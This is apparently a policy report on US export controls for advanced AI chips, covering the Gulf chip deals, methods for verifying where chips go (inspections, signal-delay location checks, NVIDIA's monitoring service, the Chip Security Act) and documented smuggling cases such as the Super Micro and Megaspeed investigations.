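The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists the approved parties: the UAE government, G42, its cloud business Core42, and eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI). The rule sets no limit on how many chips they can buy. It does not cover other Emirati state-owned companies, though BIS intends to look favourably on applications involving MGX, a state-owned investment firm.

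BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's military support in the US war with Iran, its export controls, and the American officer stationed there to help stop diversion. It also cited Emirati investment in the United States, which it valued at more than $1tn. *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*, published on Mondaq by the law firm Crowell & Moring, links chip access to the UAE's renewed promise of "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure. The rule sets no amount or deadline for that investment.

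The exemption for G42 and Core42 ends on 6 April 2027. BIS explains in its introduction to the rule that by then they must "become U.S. companies" or apply to keep their status. Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such a condition and did not know how G42 could meet it. G42 might register in an American state, sell a majority of its shares to an American company, or put its most sensitive business under a separate American-controlled board, much as foreign-owned defence contractors do. Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the exemption without restructuring.

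The rule's binding text ends the exemption on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. It does not mention becoming American, so G42 could restructure and still depend on a decision by BIS.

Becoming a US company would also be a poor substitute for an access check, because registering in Delaware would not change who administers G42's machines or who rents them. The application would provide better evidence because BIS considers a company's compliance record, but the Commerce Secretary has only 30 days to decide.

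The approved companies must still obey BIS's end-use rules, including the one on large rentals to Chinese companies.

### Qatar's chips and the pledge by nine partners

On 23 November 2026, Qatar obtained approval for up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). The security terms cover physical access, remote access and customer checks, and BIS will monitor compliance.

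The Wall Street Journal points out that this approval is much larger than the 35,000 chips that Saudi Arabia and the UAE each received in 2025. But the UAE's approved companies have had no limit since July. Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal* reports that Qatar's commerce ministry spoke of "reciprocal investments" and that its state news agency's report gave no financial commitments.

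Eight days earlier, Qatar and the UAE had signed the San Francisco Declaration along with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. All belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply of chips and the materials needed to make them. Saudi Arabia did not sign.

Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text of the declaration. The signatories agreed that protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure is a "shared endeavor", and reaffirmed the importance of cooperating to enforce their own policies against "undue access, influence, or control". They also resolved to set up working groups, including one on AI security and resilience. The declaration contains no chip numbers, inspection rights, deadlines or penalties.

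Four days after Singapore signed, BIS's remote access rule imposed its new licence requirement on advanced chips going there, so signing did not exempt a country from closer control.

### What had arrived by December 2026

Official announcements give limits on purchases but no count of deliveries, so the evidence comes mostly from companies.

| Buyer | Approved | Evidence of chips in use |
|---|---|---|
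| G42 and Core42 | 35,000 GB300-equivalents, then no limit until 6 April 2027 | No delivery count published |
| Humain | 35,000 GB300-equivalents | AMD systems running by August 2026 |
| QAI and American operators in Qatar | 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 | None yet |

In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), the UAE's ambassador to Washington gave 2026 as the date for the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE. In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described that capacity as expected that year. A month later, The National wrote about the cluster in the future tense.

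TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) carries a company announcement that AMD's MI355X chips are working in Saudi Arabia and serving customers "in the Kingdom and beyond". Some customers are therefore using the chips from abroad, but the announcement does not identify them. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that Humain expected about 6,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips, roughly a sixth of the number approved, from the last quarter of 2026, and newer models from mid-2027. Of the plan's 84 megawatts, 50 are for an unnamed American customer.

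The investment in return is equally hard to count. Core42 is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis, EnterpriseAM reports. The combined 80 megawatts would equal 40% of the capacity planned for Stargate UAE's first phase. MGX has also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, all of which need data centres, but it is unclear whether those investments count towards the promise to match.

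### Why the Gulf states accepted

Gulf governments want income from sources other than oil. Their cheap energy and available land suit data centres. From Abu Dhabi, an American cloud company could offer fast services to nearly half of the world's population. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, says AI services could become an export business for the UAE. David Bach of IMD told The National that government-backed computing could also help entrepreneurs who cannot afford their own.

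Gulf states also hope that accepting American chips, software and conditions will make them less dependent on any single foreign power. Mohammed Soliman, of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the Gulf gains autonomy over time by making itself part of America's global computing network. The benefit is uneven so far. Park describes Saudi Arabia's permission as a licence that the United States can revoke for a particular product or user, whereas the UAE has a standing place in the regulations. But the exemption for G42, Abu Dhabi's flagship company, is due to expire within months, so the company is hardly independent yet.

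The bargain has also exposed the region to physical danger. In March 2026 attacks damaged two Amazon data-centre zones in the UAE, and in September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had stored in only one zone there. Iran's Revolutionary Guard also said it had struck an Amazon site in Bahrain because the site provided intelligence to the American military.

Emirati officials have discussed keeping government systems in a "digital embassy", a data centre abroad that remains under the owner's laws. Estonia has one in Luxembourg, and Luxembourg's officials cannot enter it without Estonian approval. A Gulf state that wanted the same arrangement would be asking its host to forgo the kind of access checks that the United States demands in the Gulf.

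### Whether payment stands in for security

Supporters argue that selling chips with conditions gives Washington more control than refusing to sell. The buyer must return for replacements and software, and BIS can withdraw an exemption. Soliman sees a "genuine lock-in effect" between American cloud companies and the Gulf. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) treats the approvals as part of a wider "Compute Diplomacy" and as a regulatory precedent. Chiara Spina, a professor at the business school Insead, expects closer scrutiny to favour the UAE if it can offer exceptionally safe data centres.

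David Sacks of the White House argued in 2025 that a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach could easily prevent diversion, saying that AI hardware is "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase". He was right that inspectors can count large racks of servers, but a count would not reveal a forbidden user who rents the chips remotely. The customer checks in the agreements matter more for that risk, and most of their details are unpublished.

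Critics object to the exchange itself. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that the Abu Dhabi campus could undermine AI development in America. The promise of matching investment partly addresses his concern, but not Khan's concern that officials could use security rules to extract money.

An Abu Dhabi company bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500m. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether the purchase influenced the chip approvals, which is still unresolved. They promised to investigate if they won Congress, and they won it in November.

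The three Gulf deals do not show whether money or security counted for more. The UAE and Qatar announced larger sums than Saudi Arabia and received better terms, as critics would expect. But the UAE also has closer defence ties with the United States and hosts a BIS officer, and two-thirds of Qatar's chips are for sites that American companies will operate. The best evidence for the supporters' view would be BIS refusing chips to a country that had kept its investment promises but failed a security check.

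Reciprocal investment also raises a question about access to chips inside the United States. Core42 is acquiring computing capacity in New York and Minneapolis, where the chips need no export licence and CFIUS may have no power over a lease. If it has none, the UAE would be meeting its investment commitment at sites that neither export licensing nor CFIUS review covers.

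## What can customer checks, inspections and chip-level tools verify?

The security terms in the Gulf chip deals cover customers, buildings and remote access, and officials need a different kind of evidence for each.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares ten methods that the United States could introduce within about a year. BIS, the exporter or an independent auditor could carry them out. BIS has no system for accrediting such auditors, but Avellar and Grunewald recommend one because they expect BIS to remain short of staff and modern technology, even if Congress grants the $450m the administration has requested for 2027.

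| Method | Readiness | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced customer checks | In use | Medium | Low |
| Audits of customer checks | Needs adapting | Medium | Low |
| Comparing declared use with line of business | Needs adapting | Low | Low |
| Export document checks | Needs adapting | Low | Low |
| On-site inspections | In use | High | High |
| Fixed video cameras | Needs adapting | Medium | Moderate, during installation |
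| Guided video walkthroughs | Needs adapting | Medium | Moderate |
| Random requests to return chips | New | High | Moderate |
| Location from signal delay | New | High | Low |
| Audits of computing supplied to customers | New | Medium | Moderate |

A "high" rating means even a well-resourced buyer with state backing would find the method hard to evade. A moderately resourced buyer acting alone could defeat a method rated "low". The ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than test results.

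### Who the customer is

Exporters already have a legal duty to look into warning signs about a buyer. Most collect its name, address, incorporation date, declared affiliations and financial statements. For high-risk orders, Avellar and Grunewald propose a fuller check:

1. The customer gives its registration number, its owners, its directors, the intended use and the addresses where the chips will run.
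2. The exporter or an auditor screens those names against US lists of restricted and sanctioned parties. Software can search company filings for hidden links.
3. The exporter sends BIS a standard form confirming that it verified the owners and resolved any warning signs.

Commercial screening software already exists, so exporters could start checking customers soon. But the software depends on its data, so it can miss a buyer hiding behind shell companies whose owners appear in no public filing. The result also goes out of date if the customer's ownership changes after the sale. The paper therefore recommends these checks as a screen before export and does not count them as continuous monitoring.

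Declared use is harder to confirm. An auditor with local knowledge can compare the customer's stated plans with its registry filings and annual reports. A biology laboratory that wanted an unusual amount of computing would attract questions, but a front company could avoid them by describing itself as an AI startup. The amount of computing is also a poor warning sign for some of the worst uses, because designing a weapon may not take much.

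BIS could also audit exporters. Each exporter would submit a report on every customer receiving more than a set number of chips. BIS would compare the reports with licences and shipping records, because an exporter could leave out a customer to avoid scrutiny.

### Whether the declared equipment is present

To check records, an auditor picks a random sample of chips and traces them from the manufacturer to the final site through invoices, bills of lading, carrier tracking and warehouse logs. This works best for direct sales, but many of NVIDIA's chips pass through server builders, a few large distributors and then many small resellers, and American officials may have no access to a foreign reseller's books. Documents can also be forged. Avellar and Grunewald would use the method mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited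 customers.

The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, wants a law requiring data-centre operators to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. The government also wants to know where each site is, and which operator and large cloud companies are behind it. Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 are running.

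Malaysia's Digital Ministry expects to put a bill before Parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Malaysia has controlled the export and transit of American AI chips since July 2025, so the new law would mainly add information about chips that are supposed to stay in the country.

Officials could compare a site's imports with its power use, but Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* explains why they could not derive a reliable chip count. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 700 watts and the B200 at 1,000 watts, but their actual draw can differ. If a site draws 10 megawatts and its chips use 60% of that, the reading would fit 6,000 B200s or about 8,600 H100s at full power, or about 12,200 H100s at 70% power.

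A very large mismatch between chip imports and power use would still be informative. If a company imported 10,000 B200s but its site drew only 1 megawatt for months, officials would have good reason to ask where the chips were. The chips might still be awaiting installation, which can take a long time. A dishonest operator could also hide missing chips by running other equipment to keep the power reading high.

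The planned disclosure covers only GPUs under US export controls, as The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports. Chips exempt from disclosure could therefore draw power from the same meter. Johari has not said whether operators will have to list models and serial numbers or whether officials will inspect sites, though he has offered to answer American requests for confirmation. Without serial numbers, an operator could replace missing chips with older ones and report the same total. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* quotes him as wanting to see shipping manifests before accusing any company of re-exporting chips.

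### Where the chips are and whether they work

An on-site inspection is the most direct check. Under the procedure that Avellar and Grunewald set out, the company first sends its licence, delivery logs, a rack map and a list of serial numbers, and names the staff who will meet the inspectors. At the site, inspectors check those people's credentials, count the chips and compare a random sample of serial numbers with the list. They then photograph the equipment and report any discrepancy to BIS.

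Inspectors do not need to examine every chip. If 10% of a site's chips are missing, a random sample of 30 serial numbers has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% are missing, inspectors need about 300 for a similar chance.

Inspectors also need a record to compare their count with. BIS's filings show how many chips exporters have shipped over time, which may differ from what is on site today. Its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. The validated end-user programme for data centres did, but BIS abolished it in November 2026. Even without a list, an inspector may notice that a building is too small to hold the chips its owner has bought.

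Inspectors also have to watch for fakes. In a 2026 case, US prosecutors alleged that smugglers showed inspectors non-working replica servers with copied labels. The paper recommends confirming that machines work and checking labels for signs of tampering. A stronger test would verify a chip's identity using the secret key stored inside it.

Inspections take so much labour that Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports and for sites where another method has detected something odd. Fixed cameras would cost less, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses them to watch nuclear material. The main danger is an AI-generated feed of a room that does not exist. To reduce this risk, auditors would control the encrypted video stream, and each camera would have a digital certificate to identify it and be in view of another camera. Where fixed cameras are impractical,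 an employee can carry one and follow unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code.

Relying on any of these visits alone would be risky. IAEA inspections of Iraq's declared facilities failed to uncover the country's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. Inspectors who visited only declared data centres could similarly miss chips elsewhere.

BIS could also choose chip serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips by an established courier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. The short deadline would make it difficult to bring a chip back from another country in time.

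The disruption should be small. A study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre found that staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. At that rate, a site with 2,000 chips already replaces about nine a year. BIS would need a registry of owners, secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica, so the paper suggests starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

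### How signal delay shows location

Satellite navigation is a poor way to locate AI chips. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that the signals often cannot get through data-centre walls and that an attacker can fake them. The alternative is to time a message between the chip and a "landmark", a trusted server at a known place:

1. The manufacturer updates the chip's firmware so that it can answer the landmark.
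2. The landmark sends a message and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs a reply with its secret key.
4. The landmark checks the signature and converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

A signal covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the message has to travel both ways:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the landmark. It is probably closer, because cables rarely run straight and equipment along the way adds delay.

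How useful that result is depends on where the landmark is. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore over fibre, and a 10-millisecond reply rules out Hong Kong. The same reply to a landmark in Hanoi would not rule it out, because Hong Kong is only about 870 km from Hanoi. The Chinese border is roughly 130 km from Hanoi, so ruling out China from there would take a reply within about 1.3 milliseconds. Several landmarks in different directions can narrow down the chip's location, because it has to be within range of all of them.

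Avellar and Grunewald report that the firmware would cost under $1m and the landmarks $2.5m to $12.5m a year. NVIDIA earns $12.5m in less than half an hour at its latest quarterly profit. Engineers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100. Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to track its own AI chips across its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

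Experts disagree about how easily someone could cheat a location check based on signal delay. A commentary in the Washington Examiner argues that attackers can add delay but cannot remove it, so cheating would only widen the area where the chip might be, which would itself look suspicious. But Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could shorten the delay with private fibre and fast connections.

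Whether a private line helps a smuggler disguise a chip's location depends on how the verifier converts signal delay into distance. If the verifier assumes the fastest possible signal, a private line doesn't help. Signals travel faster through air than through ordinary fibre, at close to 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would conclude from a 10-millisecond round trip that the chip could be up to 1,500 km away. If the verifier instead assumes typical internet speeds to get a tighter estimate, a private line can make a distant chip look close.

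Theft of the secret key is a more serious threat, because another machine near the landmark could then answer in the chip's place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their method recognised up to 100% of chips, but only in small-scale tests. An attacker could also take over a landmark and falsify its measurements. Given these weaknesses, the "high" rating for signal delay seems too generous when the adversary has a state's resources.

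The method also works only after someone has installed a chip and connected it to a network, so a smuggler could divert the chip in transit. According to Garattoni's *EUA incluem rastreador espião em servidores de IA, diz agência*, Reuters reported in 2025 that American authorities had hidden trackers in some server shipments. Such trackers could cover part of that gap.

### What NVIDIA offers

NVIDIA already sells a service that can help locate chips. NVIDIA (2026) describes Fleet Intelligence, generally available since May 2026, as a monitoring service for owners of many GPUs. A small program installed on the owner's servers sends NVIDIA's cloud service an inventory and readings of power, temperature and faults. The service can also check that a chip's firmware is genuine. NVIDIA has said that communication delays between a chip and NVIDIA's servers can be used to approximate the chip's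 location, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

The service was optional at first. Jacobs judged it unlikely to stop smugglers, who could decline to install it (*Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*). On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require the service at "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that this will let NVIDIA verify the identity and location of chips during BIS inspections. NVIDIA will also visit customers after delivery.

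NVIDIA has announced neither a start date for the requirement nor a method for confirming location during an audit, and the cryptographic identity check covers its two newest chip generations but not the one that includes the H100, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The service covers just over 100,000 GPUs, about a fifth of the number the UAE reportedly hoped to buy each year. The requirement would not apply to a company that buys chips for its own use, because such a company is not a neocloud.

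NVIDIA objects most firmly to kill switches. In August 2025 it opposed any feature that would let someone remotely disable exported chips without the user's consent, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

NVIDIA's position on tracking has been less clear. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA has not confirmed his account. It is hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for connected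 data centres, when NVIDIA has decided to impose its own software on neoclouds.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some form of checking compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. Under the committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips exported or transferred abroad within a year of the act becoming law. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether a chip had been diverted.

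Location tracking is one way to comply, but the definition also includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories", and the Commerce Department would decide what to accept. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so a dishonest operator could prepare for each visit. The objection is sound, though the department could require surprise visits in its rules.

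Manufacturers would also have to report suspected diversion. The bill does not require kill switches or geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a set area), according to *The Chip Security Act*, a page from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill.

The act is close to becoming law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that negotiators needed to include it in the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the text changed little in the negotiations and that either location tracking or inventory monitoring would satisfy it. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

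The act applies to chips abroad, so it would not require any mechanism for chips that stay at an American site such as the Ohio campus, whoever owned or rented the site.

### Who is using how much

To find out how computing time is divided among customers, auditors need the operator's own logs. Under the procedure in Avellar and Grunewald, a cloud provider would collect its records of which chips it assigned to whom, along with bills and usage data. It would calculate each customer's total, check the sum against all the hours it billed, and report to BIS or an auditor twice a year. The calculation is:

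total operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

Suppose a customer uses 1,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% of their top speed. Each chip can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, so the total is about 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations. A provider that knows only the billed hours and assumes 60% would estimate 4.6 × 10²⁴, which is about 50% too high.

Avellar and Grunewald wrote before BIS began to regulate remote access and treated these audits as preparation for possible future limits. The November 2026 rule makes part of their method useful immediately. Its threshold of 12,000,000 TPP applies to the capacity a data centre provides, so the operator needs to know how many chips of each type it has assigned to restricted companies and can ignore utilisation. Total operations matter more for judging whether a customer could have trained a large model.

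Logs show activity by account, but the account holder may be renting on someone else's behalf. A customer can also split its work among several providers. The paper suggests that providers share warning signs, as American banks do to detect fraud. A dishonest provider could alter its logs, but an auditor could check them against power records and the number of chips on site.

Some operators have no such logs. A colocation company rents space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own machines, so it may know its tenant but not who uses the tenant's chips. Malaysia's trade ministry had no details of data centres' Chinese customers in November 2026. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star this was understandable because operators had never had to disclose such details.

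### Guarantees built into the hardware

More ambitious proposals would have hardware enforce limits or report on what a chip is doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a secure processor attached to an AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for a verifier to compare with the operator's declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip connects to. An enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering.

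A simpler design would restrict the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside the group. They could still answer users' questions, because text takes little bandwidth, but they could not efficiently join thousands of others to train a large model. Verifiers would need to inspect the cables but not see any code.

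In 2024 the two researchers thought engineers could design and test one version of the secure processor in under two years and then add it to existing chips, but they expected most of the methods they reviewed to need years of research. These designs also have to withstand a state that holds the chips and can take them apart, which is harder than catching a commercial smuggler. Two years later, NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence can monitor chips but cannot restrict them.

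Foster plans a bill in 2027 that would go further than the Chip Security Act by requiring each advanced processor to verify a licence before it could operate, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Whoever issues the licences could then control whether the chips run, and buyers abroad would have to trust them.

### Privacy, trade secrets and small operators

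*Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argues that a tracking system would give hackers a new target and could reveal the location of sensitive sites. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned NVIDIA about whether such features could serve as back doors, which the company denies. Supporters reply that the owner or manufacturer would hold the location data and report only suspected diversion. A verifier running a timing check learns the chip's identity and a rough distance but never sees the customer's programs.

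Fleet Intelligence collects much more than that. NVIDIA could tell from its power and utilisation readings when a customer was training a model, which some would regard as a trade secret. NVIDIA has published the program's code so that customers can see what it sends, but they still have to trust the company with the data. A government that wanted only to confirm location could require a narrower tool. For sites that stay offline for security, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points to the bill's option of on-site audits.

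Inspections and customer reports expose other secrets, including a site's layout and client list, and many operators have promised their clients confidentiality. Tan recommends a secure reporting channel through which Malaysia could identify affected sites without exposing commercial information. A narrower request would also help, since officials enforcing the November rule need to know who the large customers are and who owns them, but not what they pay.

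Hoefer also complains that honest companies would bear the cost while sophisticated smugglers evaded verification. Avellar and Grunewald accept that smugglers could evade any single method, but answer that each one adds cost and risk, which add up when officials combine several. They would use signal delay as the routine check, follow up with video, and send inspectors where something still looked wrong.

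To limit the burden, some checks would apply only to customers above a set number of chips or hours. This would spare many small operators but encourage smugglers to place orders just below the threshold. Checking a chip's location by signal delay is the easiest method for a small operator, because the manufacturer writes the firmware and runs the landmark servers. An inspection requires document lists, a rack map and staff to escort the inspectors, even at a site with a few hundred chips.

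## Where have access checks failed, and why?

Most known failures were in checks already in use, such as a supplier's questions about its customer, export paperwork and visits to the buyer's site. Nearly all concern NVIDIA chips that went, or may have gone, to China. The prosecutors' accounts below are allegations, except where a defendant has pleaded guilty.

### False end users

The largest criminal case involves an American server manufacturer that prosecutors do not name, but all three defendants worked for or with Super Micro, which builds servers around NVIDIA's chips. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a co-founder, a manager in the Taiwan office and an outside broker had a company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5bn of servers in 2024 and 2025, and false documents named that company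 as the end user. A logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

The manufacturer's compliance team, which had to approve the sales, audited the buyer's warehouse in August 2025. A Commerce Department officer inspected the stored servers that December. The defendants allegedly prepared for the visits by setting out the dummy servers and using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto them. Avellar and Grunewald recount that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

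Surveillance footage of the preparations gave prosecutors some of their best evidence. They have not disclosed what first raised suspicion, but BIS had stopped shipments to the buyer long before the indictment, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The charges against the other two are unresolved, and Super Micro is not a defendant.

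A simple estimate of the order's power needs might have exposed the buyer earlier. Epoch AI estimates the order at about 80,000 chips. At roughly 2 kilowatts each, they would need 160 megawatts, about as much as a full-size EU gigafactory. According to the indictment, the buyer had nowhere near the capacity to store or use so many servers.

In a similar scheme in October 2023, a man claiming to represent a Thai company ordered 750 servers for about $170m, 600 of which contained controlled chips, according to the Justice Department. The purchase fell through within months, and The Daily Signal reports that NVIDIA and Super Micro tipped off federal investigators. NVIDIA told the trade magazine CRN that its "due diligence process works well" (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*).

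Both cases involved a front company, but in the larger one prosecutors accuse senior people on the seller's side of helping it. A supplier's checks can stop a dishonest customer but are much weaker against the supplier's own executives, who know what the compliance team will ask. *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, concludes more broadly that companies cannot be left to police themselves.

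### Relabelled goods and resale

A buyer inside the United States needs no export licence, so a smuggler can buy chips there and only has to hide them when they leave. In Operation Gatekeeper, a federal investigation in Texas, Alan Hao Hsu admitted using his company to smuggle NVIDIA chips. TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips* reports that workers at an American warehouse replaced NVIDIA's labels with ones for an invented brand, "Sandkyan". The export check relied on what the shipper declared. Agents arrested Hsu in October 2025 and later arrested two other people, one of whom ran the American subsidiary of a Chinese technology company.

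Other smugglers send goods through third countries with false paperwork. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, over more than $300m of servers that allegedly reached China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. The buyers included the Chinese government, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

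American law gives suppliers little reason to follow chips through such chains. Avellar and Grunewald explain that NVIDIA and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does unless they know it intends to divert the chips. The foreign reseller is liable, but BIS often needs another government's help to see the reseller's records.

Reporters found much of the resale market by contacting sellers. Selling these chips is legal within China, so dealers advertise them. Epoch AI reports that in 2024 The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops. One vendor described customers ordering 200 or 300 chips at a time.

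### Megaspeed and computing power rented abroad

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is under investigation for possible chip diversion. Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad through it, a practice US rules allowed for years. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no government has charged it.

Fakti's *Reuters* summarises internal documents, reviewed by Reuters, that record $13.3bn of Megaspeed deals in 2024 and 2025. Apex, a Singaporean company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba, paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2bn in advance for computing capacity. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged assets as security in deals with a company linked to Alibaba. The customer therefore also provided finance, and it did not need to own shares to get the computing power. The documents do not prove that any chips went to China.

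The checks on Megaspeed concerned its owners and the location of its chips. No check covered the rental itself when the contracts began in 2024, though BIS now disputes that the largest rentals were legal.

| Check | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA vets Megaspeed as a cloud partner | November 2023 | Approved, with Alibaba's orders counting in its favour |
| NVIDIA visits sites in Malaysia | Before mid-May 2025 | No evidence of diversion, according to NVIDIA |
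| BIS and Singaporean officers visit | June 2025 | Criminal investigation follows |
| NVIDIA visits again | June 2025 | NVIDIA suspects that Megaspeed is hiding some boxes and puts it on a "no sell" list |
| NVIDIA visits again | October 2025 | Chips where they should be, according to NVIDIA |
| Bloomberg compares trade records with NVIDIA's count | November 2025 | Imports exceed the chips NVIDIA saw by tens of thousands |

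Most of these details come from *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?* in The Business Times. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, while NVIDIA had recorded the equivalent of about 86,000. After Bloomberg asked about the gap, NVIDIA checked separate warehouses and confirmed that boards of the disputed type were there, but an official would not say how many. If the other roughly 50,000 chips were all in storage, none were diverted, but it would be unusual to buy so many and leave them unused for months.

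The "no sell" list also had a gap. In November 2025, five months after being listed, Speedmatrix imported 17,544 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, shipped by a company that assembles servers for NVIDIA. NVIDIA's general counsel testified that NVIDIA may not have told its assemblers about the block. NVIDIA had also not mentioned the block in its public statements that October.

Governments also had incomplete information. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say their investigation began in 2024, when monitoring picked up suspicious activity. Singapore began an inquiry in February 2025 but learned of US interest only in June. It has since complained that the United States gave it "limited information or assistance". Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six people, although police found insufficient evidence that the former chief executive committed offences over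 suspected false declarations (The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026)).

Malaysia did not require a permit to import the chips. Its trade ministry visited data centres that Speedmatrix used, but denied that routine visits had cleared anyone, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*.

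In late November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies, including Apex and Speedmatrix, on the Entity List because of a "significant risk" of diversion. It made no finding that diversion had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). Alibaba calls Apex's listing a mistake.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argues that the listing will have almost no effect on purchases of NVIDIA chips, because BIS left out a provision that extends such listings to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that a separate rule already covers advanced chips worldwide. The second view seems stronger for the most advanced chips, since BIS would now refuse a licence by default.

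### A year of sales to Chinese companies abroad

Uncertainty about which rules BIS was enforcing may have caused a much larger gap. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that suppliers need a licence to sell advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The Jakarta Post (2026) traces the gap to the May 2025 decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

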